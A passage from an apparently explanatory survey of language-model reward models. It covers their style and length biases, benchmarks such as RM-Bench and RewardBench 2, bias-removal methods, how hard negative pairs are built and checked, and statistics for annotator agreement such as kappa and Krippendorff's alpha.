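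The same experiments show why the overall average can mislead. With a new scoring layer on the small model Phi-3.5-mini, average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 59.8%. But easy accuracy rose from 79.1% to 92.2% while hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%, so the reward model relied on style more than before.

It is less certain how well RM-Bench predicts the quality of a language model trained with a given reward model. Across four reward models, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the trained language models' results on downstream tasks, compared with a reported 0.21 for RewardBench. Neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level.

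### Choosing among several good responses

Developers rarely need a reward model to reject off-topic responses. In best-of-n selection, a language model generates n responses to one prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A capable language model will usually produce n responses that are fluent and on topic, so what the reward model learned about off-topic text doesn't affect the choice. If it gives length more weight than accuracy, it can pick a long response over a more accurate one.

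Reinforcement learning can magnify small errors in the scores. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the language model generates a group of responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides by the standard deviation, and makes responses with positive results more likely. Suppose the group is the three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one would get −0.65, the short wrong one −0.76 and the long wrong one +1.41. Training would make the correct explanation less likely and the long wrong one more likely, even though the original scores differed by less than 0.2.

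In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B with a reward model that scored 44.6% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. The model's average response grew from 274 words to 331, but its quality, which Claude Sonnet 5 graded from 1 to 10, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29. Trained instead with a version of the reward model edited to rely less on style, Qwen3-4B averaged 285 words per response and its quality reached 4.53. Llama-3.2-3B also wrote shorter responses with the edited reward model, but its quality was the same with either version.

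*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is closer to best-of-n selection. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one correct response and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes only if it scores the correct response highest. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time. Reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and the format alone could account for much of that. A model that ranks the correct response above a single wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

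Many of the wrong responses are hard negatives. To test factual accuracy, the researchers told language models to make subtle errors. To test focus, they altered the prompt slightly before generating the rejected responses, so those responses answer a slightly different question. Other prompts add a strict condition, such as avoiding the letter u, that only one of the four responses meets. The difficulty varies a lot between these groups. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which scored highest overall, was right 98.4% of the time on focus but only 66.3% on strict conditions.

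The benchmark also tests whether a reward model gives good responses similar scores. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the differences among the right ones. Otherwise, reinforcement learning may teach the language model to say "red" every time. A pair with one obviously worse response doesn't show whether a reward model can do this.

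Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with results in best-of-n selection. They were less predictive of results in reinforcement learning, because performance could fall sharply if the reward model came from a different model family than the language model being trained.

### Why annotators' agreement can mislead

Two people will almost always agree that the kangaroo sentence is a worse answer than "Canberra", but a pair with such a predictable label provides little information. A dataset can therefore have very high annotator agreement because most of its pairs are this easy to judge.

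By comparison, *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts agreement on Anthropic's early preference data at about 63%. The difference alone doesn't mean that Anthropic's annotators were less careful than a team that agreed on 95% of easy pairs.

Easy pairs are also a poor test of an individual annotator's skill. An annotator who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will still label the kangaroo pair correctly. Suppose a check consists of 90 easy pairs and 10 close ones. Someone who gets every easy pair right and guesses on the rest will label 95 pairs correctly on average, while someone who also gets nine of the ten close pairs right will label 99 correctly. With 100 close pairs, the same two people would score about 50 and 90. A team that saw only the first check might reasonably give both of them difficult work.

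### Removing the bias after the fact

If a reward model has already learned a shortcut, developers can try to remove it without collecting new pairs. Liu and colleagues' method, BiasReducer, changes only the weights that the final layer applies to the response's representation. They found directions in the representation that correspond to attributes such as length, formatting, confidence and flattery, and subtracted part of the weights along these directions. For each new dataset, the method selects the attributes that seem to influence the scores most, and it doesn't need the correct labels to do so.

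In the three-feature example, the edit would change the weights from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0, 0), and the short right answer would then get the higher score. In real representations, a direction for length may also contain some information about quality, so the method limits how much each edit can reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs.

Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for the better of two methods that retrained the reward model. On human votes in which style and preference conflicted, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still only about the level of guessing.

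*Patterning in Practice* instead changes how much each existing training pair counts. Wang and colleagues estimated how increasing a pair's weight would change the reward model's loss on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. They then computed weights that should make the model worse on the easy part and better on the hard part, and trained a new 9-billion-parameter reward model on the reweighted data. A second version set separate targets for each subject. They compared both versions with published results for SteerRM, which edits a reward model without retraining it.

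| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, 3 targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Reweighting, 15 targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| SteerRM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |

Normal accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. The reward models had become less dependent on style, but no better at telling right responses from wrong ones when the styles matched. The first version gained 14 points on hard comparisons and lost 14 on easy ones. Because the reweighting used RM-Bench to set the weights, RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 and 4.3 points.

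Better data has helped more. Normal accuracy rose from 74.7% in the first generation of Skywork models to 96.9% in the strongest model of the second. For the second generation, people used search engines and other tools to verify a core set of pairs. Over eight rounds, the researchers looked for pairs that the current reward model ranked wrongly, retrieved similar ones from public data, and had language models relabel them using the human-verified examples as a guide. Automatic filtering then extended the collection to 26 million pairs.

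This doesn't isolate the effect of hard negatives, because the scale, the labels and the selection of pairs all changed together. The gain on RM-Bench may also be inflated, since its prompts come from public sources. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, against 75.4% for the older 70-billion-parameter reward model, but its lead was smaller on RewardBench 2, where most prompts were previously unpublished (84.1% to 76.5%). Still, no method of removing bias has come close to these gains. Removing a shortcut can stop a reward model from missing errors it can already detect, but it cannot train the model to detect new ones.

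Editing by attribute also requires someone to name the attribute. In *More is Less*, the problem remained after controlling for length, formatting and relevance, so a method that removes only known biases might have missed it too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on RewardBench 2, and applied its own removal method only to the simpler biases it studied.

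### What easy pairs are still good for

Easy pairs teach distinctions that hard negatives leave out. If both responses in every pair are on topic, the reward model gets no signal to penalise an irrelevant response. That could matter during reinforcement learning, when a language model may drift into text unlike anything in the training pairs. Pairs that contrast a refusal with harmful instructions are also fairly easy to label, and the reward models of 2024 did best on safety in RM-Bench, with averages of up to 95.7%.

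Easy pairs also get cleaner labels. An annotator in a hurry will still reject the kangaroo sentence, but may miss one wrong word in an explanation of quantum physics. This is one reason to train on pairs with strong preferences, a strategy evaluated in a later section. Wang and colleagues found some support for using pairs of moderate difficulty. Their safest models came from data in which a simple classifier could separate the chosen and rejected responses moderately well. Results were worse when the two were hardest to separate, and the researchers suspected weak or contradictory labels.

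Pairs from different models did no obvious harm outside safety either. Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 56% and 58% on five tests of general ability, whichever kind of pair it was trained on. These tests mostly measure knowledge and common sense, which a language model has largely acquired before DPO, so they may not be sensitive to the quality of the pairs.

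## How hard negatives are made and checked

Developers can look for hard negatives among responses that models have already written, or they can make a response worse on purpose. A negative found by searching contains a mistake that a model really made, but a judge still has to decide which response is worse. Making a response worse on purpose provides the label, but the label can be wrong because a model told to write an incorrect answer will sometimes write a correct one. Deliberate errors may also leave traces in the text, and a reward model can learn to detect those traces instead of the errors.

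### Sampling both responses from one model

The simplest procedure samples several responses to a prompt from one capable model and has a judge pick a better and a worse one. Because the same model writes both responses, authorship can't serve as a shortcut for telling them apart. The weakness is that the judge must often choose between responses that are about equally good. In an example from *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), a user wants help making an insulting claim about someone, and both sampled responses go along with the request. The language model that labelled the pair gave one response a 58% chance of being better, and about 60% of the labels in that dataset were even closer to 50%.

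Anyprefer pairs the best and worst of five responses, then has another model score each pair as a second check. If the score is below a threshold, the system revises its prompts and generates the pair again. In their text experiments, however, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o both to rank the responses and to score the pairs. If GPT-4o misjudged a response when ranking it, it could easily make the same mistake when scoring the pair.

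### Prompting the two responses apart

Yang and colleagues' own method, RLCD, does not use a judge. It gives one model two versions of a prompt, for example with a note in parentheses that asks for a harmless response in one version and a harmful one in the other. It automatically labels the response to the "harmless" version as chosen. The two versions are otherwise worded as similarly as possible, so the responses differ mainly in harmfulness.

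Pairs sampled from the same prompt have noisy labels, but they lie close to the boundary between better and worse responses, where a classifier usually has the most to learn. Using opposed prompts makes the labels more accurate but the contrast within each pair coarser.

Label noise can greatly increase the number of pairs needed. As a rough example, suppose one labeller is wrong on 40% of pairs and another on 5%, both at random. Each wrong label cancels a right one, so the average training signal is 20% of what perfect labels would give for the first labeller and 90% for the second. If the pairs are otherwise equally informative, the first labeller needs about (0.9/0.2)², or 20, times as many for the same precision. Close pairs labelled by a poor judge are therefore worth including only if each is far more informative than a coarse pair.

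Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches by producing data with each, using LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. They then measured how often the resulting preference models matched human labels.

| How the pairs were made | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, labelled by the 7B model | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| Opposed prompts, 7B model | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| Same prompt, labelled by the 30B model | 45.7% | 66.2% |
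| Opposed prompts, 30B model | 55.9% | 66.7% |

Opposed prompts did better in every case, although 52.4% is barely above guessing. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the responses, Yang and colleagues kept the responses from the opposed prompts but had the LLaMA model relabel them. GPT-4 then compared the outputs of language models trained on each version. With the 7B model, GPT-4 rated the outputs from training on the original labels better 76 to 89% of the time, depending on the task. With the 30B model, the range was 36 to 55%, so relabelling was about as good overall.

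The advantage of opposed prompts thus depended on having a weak judge. Yang and colleagues suggested that developers with a strong enough judge could make the two responses more similar. Judges are now far better than LLaMA-30B, which weakens the case for coarse contrasts when a judge can assess the responses reliably.

Opposed prompts can also produce false negatives. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that a model may misunderstand the instruction, or that the "negative" response may be better by chance. Its method therefore also has the model score its own responses, again by comparing two contrasting prompts.

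### Getting the bad answer from the stronger model

Pairing a strong model's chosen answer with a weak model's rejected one creates the authorship shortcut described earlier. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) reversed this pairing in *OffsetBias*. For each original instruction, they had GPT-4 write a similar instruction that asked for something different, then answer it. They used that answer as the rejected response to the original instruction. The chosen response was an answer to the original instruction from GPT-3.5, a weaker model, or in some cases an existing reference answer.

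If the original question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the altered one might be "What is the largest city in Australia?" GPT-4 might then write a polished paragraph about Sydney, which becomes the rejected response. It looks better than the chosen response, a plain sentence naming Canberra, but doesn't answer the original question.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the same idea for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* models. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the prompts and wrote the good answers, and the newer, stronger DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote the off-topic ones. The team considered using the stronger model for the bad answers crucial, because the pairs would otherwise be too easy for the reward model. Their full dataset had 82,000 pairs, about 46,000 of them from two public collections with human labels.

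The three-feature example shows why the reversal can help. Its easy pair had the difference (1, 1, 1). A reversed pair, where the wrong answer is the long, formatted one, has the difference (1, −1, −1). In an equal mix of the two, the entries for length and formatting cancel, and only the weight on correctness grows. Training on reversed pairs alone would teach the reward model to prefer short, plain answers. Park and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend their dataset only as a supplement to other preference data.

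The method produces a false negative if the two instructions mean the same thing. If the altered question were "Which city is the seat of Australia's government?", GPT-4's answer to it would also be correct for the original. Park and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether the instructions in each pair were equivalent, and the NVIDIA team checked its rewrites by hand and with a judge model. These checks don't cover the chosen response, which comes from a weaker model and may contain mistakes.

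### Planting an error in a good answer

Off-topic answers mainly teach a reward model to check whether a response addresses the question. To teach it to recognize false statements, developers can add an error to an otherwise good answer. Meta did this in 2024 for the version of Llama 3 that handles images. A language model changed objects or attributes in good answers, or put mistakes into calculations, and the edited answers became the rejected responses. The caption edits described earlier work in the same way.

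In a second part of OffsetBias, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a faulty answer from scratch. The prompt specified one of five faults (a wrong fact, an incomplete answer, irrelevant material, a missing part, or a departure from the instruction) and included an example. The example for a wrong fact was a description of the kookaburra that was correct except for the claim that the bird is native to Korea. The chosen response was a reference answer from an existing dataset.

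How well strong models write wrong answers on request seems to depend on the request. Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that would exploit a particular bias in judges, but struggled to get answers of the right difficulty. Asking for a type of error worked better. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues also asked strong models for subtly wrong answers, without success, and they don't explain why.

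*StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) trains vision-language models to solve problems in numbered steps. Wrong solutions that a model produces naturally may contain several errors that affect each other, so the researchers made hard negatives by taking solutions in which the model reached the right answer and having a stronger language model rewrite exactly one step. They then trained the problem-solving model itself, not a separate reward model, to find the altered step and to pick the correct version when the two appeared in random order.

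Changing only one step of a correct solution can make the error too easy to find. Suppose a solution calculates the area of a floor as 4 × 5 = 20 square metres, and then its cost as 20 × 3 = 60 dollars. If the editor changes the first step to 4 × 5 = 24 but leaves the second unchanged, a model can notice that 24 has become 20 without checking any multiplication. A person or model that made the mistake naturally would probably have continued with 24.

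### Editing an agent's work

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. Its trajectory is the full record of its messages, its tool calls and the tools' replies. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether judges can tell good trajectories from flawed ones.

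About 70% of the trajectories are unedited. The researchers ran agents built on different models several times on the same tasks, which yielded both good solutions and natural mistakes. Fixed rules produced another 8%. A rule might drop one of the user's constraints, swap one name for another, change a number in a budget, or make the agent repeat a failed tool call unchanged. The intended error in these trajectories is always known, but a small set of rules may create patterns that a reward model can memorise.

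For the remaining 22%, a language model made small edits to trajectories, many of which had scored highly. It changed only the agent's text and left the tool calls and replies as they were. Each edit introduced one kind of fault, so the style stayed plausible. For example, the agent might keep planning around a budget that the user has since changed.

The researchers did not try to include equal numbers of each type of task. When they tried to add more examples of rare types, especially refusals of unsafe requests, the negatives tended to be uninformative or to show signs of how they were made.

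### Sampling wrong answers and confirming them

Natural errors are easy to find in mathematics and programming. A model attempts the same problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Failed attempts can serve as rejected responses and passing ones as chosen responses. False negatives are rare if the answer key is right. The chosen responses are less reliable, because a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

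A model may not make any wrong attempts at an easy problem. For *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) wanted four wrong answers to each problem. If the model kept answering correctly, they made wrong answers by substituting an operator or flipping a sign.

They did not use these answers as rejected responses. They used them to score individual reasoning steps, by measuring how each step changed the model's probabilities for the right and wrong answers:

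score(step) = log[ p(right | step)/p(right) ] − average of log[ p(wrong | step)/p(wrong) ]

Here p(right) is the model's probability of the right answer before it reads the step, and p(right | step) is the probability after. The average is over the wrong answers. A step that doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one scores log 2 + log 2, or about 1.4, while a step that doubles all of them scores zero. Plausible wrong answers therefore stop a step from getting credit just because it makes every likely answer more probable.

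The usual alternative is to have the model complete the solution many times from each step and count how often it gets the right answer. Lee and colleagues labelled the steps in 84% less time, and the resulting reward model scored 58.8 on PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgments, compared with 38.8 for the usual method. Because the whole labelling method changed, the comparison doesn't show how much the wrong answers contributed.

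### Selecting answers that fool the current model

Most wrong attempts at a problem are easy to reject, so developers may want to label only the convincing ones. Lightman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, where they trained reward models to judge each step of a mathematical solution. They first trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each problem. They then filled 80% of the main training set with the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong final answers, and the other 20% with the highest-scoring solutions left, whether right or wrong.

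They estimated that this selection made the data about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. The estimate compares the slopes of two fitted lines, and the model trained on the largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, performed slightly below its line. They also tried retraining the selecting model as new data came in, but the process was unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting reward models were no better.

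Selection worked here because checking the final answer showed that a convincing solution was wrong. Without such a check, a supposedly bad response might score high simply because it is good, as with the reworded Canberra sentence.

### Confirming that the negative is wrong

If no answer key exists, developers usually rely on another model to check the negatives. Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to find and remove answers that were meant to be faulty but were correct by accident. They then filtered for difficulty by discarding pairs that two existing judge models both ranked correctly. These two steps removed about 60% of the generated pairs and left 8,504.

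The wrongness check has to work well because a difficulty filter raises the share of false negatives. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates are false negatives, and that the filter drops a pair when two judges both agree with its label. If the judges guess independently on the false negatives, they will both agree with the label a quarter of the time, so the filter will keep 7.5 of the 10 on average. If it keeps 30% of the 90 real negatives, or 27, false negatives will make up 22% of the remaining pairs. Removing nine of the ten false negatives before filtering would reduce that share to under 3%.

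In Plan-RewardBench, three judge models score each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median becomes its score. If the scores differ by two points or more, or the judges disagree about a serious fault, the trajectory goes through another round of review, and the researchers discard it if it remains unclear. The judges are different models from those that generated the trajectories, which makes shared blind spots less likely. After the trajectories are paired, a separate judge compares the two in each pair directly, and the benchmark keeps only the pairs where this judge agrees with the label.

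Two people then judged 291 of the pairs independently. Their kappa ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across task types. This agreement supports the labels, but the earlier steps had already removed many of the pairs that people would probably disagree on.

Some checks confirm only that an edit changed the text. In StructReward, a program keeps a rewritten solution if exactly one step has changed materially and the format is still valid. This removes edits that did nothing, but a step can change without becoming wrong. For example, the program might accept a rewrite of 4 × 5 = 20 as "five rows of four make 20". Li and colleagues don't describe any check that the new step is wrong. A program could check a calculation by recomputing it, but other kinds of reasoning would need a judge.

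### Matching length and style

A negative can be wrong in the intended way and still be easy to spot for another reason. Length is the simplest feature to test. If picking the shorter response identifies the chosen one much more than half the time, the pairs contain a shortcut. Park and colleagues found that a judge model's accuracy began to fall when the bad response was more than twice as long as the good one. In the test set they built alongside OffsetBias, they edited the responses to stay below this ratio, except in the examples meant to test for length bias.

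It also helps to give the generator a target. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) trained models to extract the points on which two accounts of an event agree or conflict. Their rejected responses mostly came from a small, 1-billion-parameter model. If that model gave no suitable output, they generated a response with the wrong content but about the same length and structure as the correct one. For Plan-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues considered length and the proportion of text that came from tools when selecting pairs.

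### Testing for traces of the editing

To detect subtler differences, developers can train a small classifier to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones without the prompts. This works especially well for off-topic negatives, since an off-topic response is a good answer to some other question. Nothing about it is wrong without the prompt, so a classifier that scores above 50% on new pairs must be using style, length or subject matter.

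Planted errors need a different test, because a classifier might recognise a false statement without the prompt. The editing model can make harmless changes to some correct answers, such as replacing a word with a synonym. If a classifier can tell the edited answers from untouched ones, editing leaves a trace unrelated to correctness. Developers can remove much of this trace by having the same model edit the chosen responses too, without changing their meaning.

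OffsetBias would probably fail the first test. GPT-4 wrote 88% of the rejected responses and Claude 3 Opus wrote the rest, while the chosen responses came from various other models. Park and colleagues themselves suggest that part of the improvement may come from learning to reject the qualities of GPT-4's writing. That could help when ordinary preference data favours GPT-4's style too much, but it's different from learning to detect errors. Li and colleagues report no test for editing traces in StructReward.

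### What happens when researchers leave the hard negatives out

The most detailed evidence comes from OffsetBias. Park and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge responses by writing out a verdict instead of giving a score. They trained it on 268,000 ordinary preference examples, with and without their 8,504 hard pairs. Adding the pairs raised its average accuracy from 63.7% to 76.3% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response often looks more attractive. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat comparisons, rose from 73.7% to 77.9%.

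They then removed each kind of hard pair in turn. HHH in the table is a benchmark of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The averages here weight every example equally.

| Hard pairs in the training data | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |
| No off-topic answers | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| No answers with planted errors | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

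The off-topic pairs made a large difference on LLMBar and almost none on the other two benchmarks. LLMBar includes pairs made with the procedure that Park and colleagues adapted, so the judge may partly have learned to recognise pairs made that way. The planted errors improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points on all three benchmarks, which is better evidence that the judge learned a general skill.

Park and colleagues also trained a reward model with the hard pairs and merged its weights with those of an existing model. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 80.7% in the Chat Hard category and from 86.4% to 90.6% in reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 97.2% in ordinary chat. In their own test set, the merged model ranked 14 of 17 length-bias pairs correctly, up from 7. On pairs where the wrong answer repeats familiar knowledge instead of following the instruction, it ranked 7 of 12 correctly,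 down from 11. These samples are small, but the results suggest that countering some biases can make others worse.

For StructReward, Li and colleagues removed the rewritten solutions from training and kept everything else the same. The average over four benchmarks fell from 64.4% to 63.0%, and the largest drop was on MathVista, from 81.0% to 78.7%. Each figure comes from a single trained model. Removing the rewritten solutions also left one fewer source of training examples, so some of the difference may come from the amount of training rather than the rewriting itself.

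These comparisons show that adding the hard pairs helped, but not that it helped because the pairs were hard, since none of them replaced the hard pairs with the same number of easy ones. The caption experiments described earlier come closer to testing this, because they changed the kind of negative. Editing captions instead of swapping them raised accuracy by about 2 points, much less than most of the gains on adversarial tests.

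Some developers use hard negatives without publishing any such test. Wang and colleagues compared versions of the Nemotron-Cascade reward model built on different language models, and their RewardBench scores ranged from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion. They did not report a version trained without the off-topic pairs, so it's unclear how much those pairs contributed.

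## How agreement between annotators is measured

The two people who checked the pairs in Plan-RewardBench reached kappas between 0.71 and 0.86, while Anthropic's early preference data had a raw agreement of about 63%. These numbers are on different scales, and neither directly measures how often the annotators were right. Agreement figures also depend on how researchers treat ties, and some depend on which side of the screen each response was on.

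### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of response pairs that two annotators label the same way, with no correction for chance. With three or more annotators, researchers usually average over every combination of two people. Some count only the items on which everyone agrees, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it. If three annotators each independently pick the better response 84% of the time, any two will agree on 73% of response pairs, but all three will agree on only 60%.

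Two people who toss coins agree half the time, so a raw agreement of 50% shows no skill at all. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (a − e)/(1 − e)

Here a is the raw agreement, and e is the agreement expected if the two annotators labelled independently but each still picked the left response as often as they actually did. If the first annotator picks the left response in a share p₁ of pairs and the second in a share p₂, then e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

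If both annotators pick each side half the time, e is 0.5 and the formula reduces to κ = 2a − 1. A raw agreement of 88% then gives a kappa of 0.76, and 63% gives 0.26. If a team shuffles the sides and allows no ties, kappa therefore adds no information to raw agreement unless the annotators favour one side. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, calculate that two raters who each independently give one label 70% of the time will agree on 58% of items. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the raw agreement.

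### How the layout changes kappa

Suppose two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of responses. One response in each pair comes from a stronger model, and both annotators usually prefer it. They disagree on 12 pairs. In 6 of them, only the first annotator prefers the stronger model's response, and in the other 6, only the second does.

| Layout | Both pick left | Both pick right | Disagree | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
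|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model always on the left | 85 | 3 | 12 | 88% | 84% | 0.27 |
| Sides randomised | 44 | 44 | 12 | 88% | 50% | 0.76 |

In the first layout, each annotator picks the left response 91% of the time, so e, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.91² + 0.09², or about 0.84. The observed agreement of 88% is therefore only about 4 points above chance, out of a possible 16. Randomising the sides lowers e to 0.5, so the same 88% is 38 points above chance, out of a possible 50, even though the annotators may have preferred exactly the same texts in both cases.

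The value is only 0.27 because the annotators mostly disagree about which pairs are exceptions, where the weaker model's response is better. At least one of them preferred the weaker model's response in 15 pairs, but both did in only 3. This matters when pairs come from a strong and a weak model, because two annotators who recognised the stronger model's style and picked it 91% of the time, without reading further, would already agree on 84% of pairs.

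Even when the sides are randomised, kappa depends on how the researchers record the labels. If they record each label as "stronger model" or "weaker model" instead of "left" or "right", the kappa for the randomised layout goes back to 0.27. Published kappas are therefore comparable only if the labels meant the same thing and were about equally common. If a paper also gives the raw agreement, a, readers can compute 2a − 1. For two labels this is Bennett's S, an older coefficient that James (2026) describes in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures. S is 0.76 in both layouts because it assumes that all labels are equally likely, but for the same reason it doesn't correct for a habit of picking the left side.

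A mild imbalance between labels makes little difference to kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends alternatives to kappa once one label makes up more than 60% of the total, but 88% agreement still gives a kappa of 0.75 when that share is 60%, and 0.68 when it is 75%. If one annotator always gives the same label, raw agreement equals chance agreement, so kappa is zero however often the two annotators agree. This happened in some of the checks in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, where the annotators judged most items to be correct.

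### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2001 for data in which agreement is high and one label dominates. It has the same form as kappa but replaces e with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of p₁ and p₂. In the example, AC1 rises from 0.76 with randomised sides to 0.86 with the stronger model always on the left, while kappa falls.

Gwet assumed that raters guess at random on some items and are certain about the others, and that an even split between labels suggests a lot of guessing. Annotators probably do guess on close pairs. But when each response is randomly assigned to a side, the labels split evenly whether or not anyone guesses, so the split doesn't indicate how much guessing there was.

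Vach and Gerke object to AC1's estimate of chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), because it is the probability that two independent raters disagree. If two annotators each pick the left response 90% of the time without reading anything, they agree on 82% of pairs. Kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.78. AC1 does have a practical advantage. In simulations cited by *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), it often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. When one label dominates, AC1 is best reported alongside kappa rather than instead of it.

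### Ties and graded preferences

If annotators may declare a tie, researchers must decide whether one annotator's tie agrees with another's preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, with two students per pair. The students preferred the first response 43% of the time, the second 37%, and neither 20%. They agreed on 59% of pairs if a tie counts as a third label, and on 81% if a tie counts as agreeing with any choice. The other values in the table follow approximately from these figures.

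| Treatment of ties | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie is a third label | 59% | 36% | 0.36 |
| Pairs with a tie left out | 72% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Tie agrees with anything | 81% | 68% | 0.40 |

The raw figures differ by 22 points even though the labels are the same. Chance agreement accounts for most of the difference, so correcting for it brings the values much closer together. The table also shows that κ = 2a − 1 no longer holds with a third label, because chance agreement is then well below 50%.

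For graded preferences, ordinary kappa is too strict. It treats "much better" against "slightly better" as a complete disagreement, just like two annotators picking opposite winners. Quadratically weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − [ Σ (i − j)² oᵢⱼ ] / [ Σ (i − j)² eᵢⱼ ]

The sums run over all combinations of grades i and j. Here oᵢⱼ is the share of pairs that the first annotator graded i and the second graded j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. To get eᵢⱼ, multiply the first annotator's share of grade i by the second's share of grade j. On a scale from −2 (first response much better) to 2 (second much better), with 0 for a tie, a difference of one step has a weight of 1. If each annotator finds a different response slightly better, their grades are two steps apart, which has a weight of 4. The largest possible disagreement has a weight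 of 16. With only two grades, the formula gives Cohen's kappa.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this coefficient in *Diverging Preferences* for two datasets with both grades and ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev coded their three choices as −1, 0 and 1 and got a coefficient of 0.40.

The numbering of the grades affects measured agreement. On a six-step scale without a tie, such as HelpSteer3-Preference's, a researcher might number the steps 1 to 6. The two "slightly better" grades are then 3 and 4, so annotators who pick opposite winners can incur a penalty of only 1, while annotators who pick the same winner but grade it 1 and 3 incur a penalty of 4. For a reward model trained only on "chosen" and "rejected", only the first disagreement matters. Numbering the steps −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 makes both penalties 4, which is better for this purpose but still not ideal.

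### More than two annotators and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of annotators per pair of responses, and the annotators can differ from pair to pair. For each pair, it takes the share of two-annotator combinations that agree. Five annotators form ten such combinations. If they split three to two, three combinations agree on one response and one agrees on the other, so the share is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. The average share over all pairs replaces a in the formula for kappa.

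The chance level is calculated from all annotators' pooled labels, and *Multi-Label Agreement* warns against calling a coefficient with this baseline Cohen's kappa. The two coefficients usually differ only slightly. Suppose one annotator picks the left side 60% of the time, another picks it 40% of the time, and they agree on 70% of pairs. Cohen's kappa is then 0.42, and the pooled coefficient is 0.40.

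Fleiss' kappa in its usual form needs the same number of labels for every pair. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't, so it suits datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference, where each pair had three to five annotators. Alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(expected disagreement)

Researchers using Krippendorff's alpha choose how to measure the distance between two labels. For a simple choice of winner, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For grades, it can be the squared difference, which makes alpha very similar to quadratically weighted kappa. The calculation uses only response pairs with at least two labels. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used the ordinal version of alpha because annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and not everyone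 rated every pair.

With two annotators and no missing labels, alpha equals Cohen's kappa only when the annotators use each label at the same rate as each other, and even then only up to a small correction for sample size. James calls the two equivalent without this condition. In the 60–40 example, alpha is 0.40, as is the other pooled coefficient.

No agreement coefficient can correct for labels that are not missing at random. For example, if annotators skip the pairs they find difficult or mark them as invalid, agreement on the remaining pairs will overstate agreement on the whole set.

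### From agreement to accuracy

Two annotators who both believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia agree perfectly about the Canberra pair. To infer accuracy from agreement, we need an assumption about mistakes. The simplest is that each annotator picks the better response with probability q, independently of the other and with the same q for every pair. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

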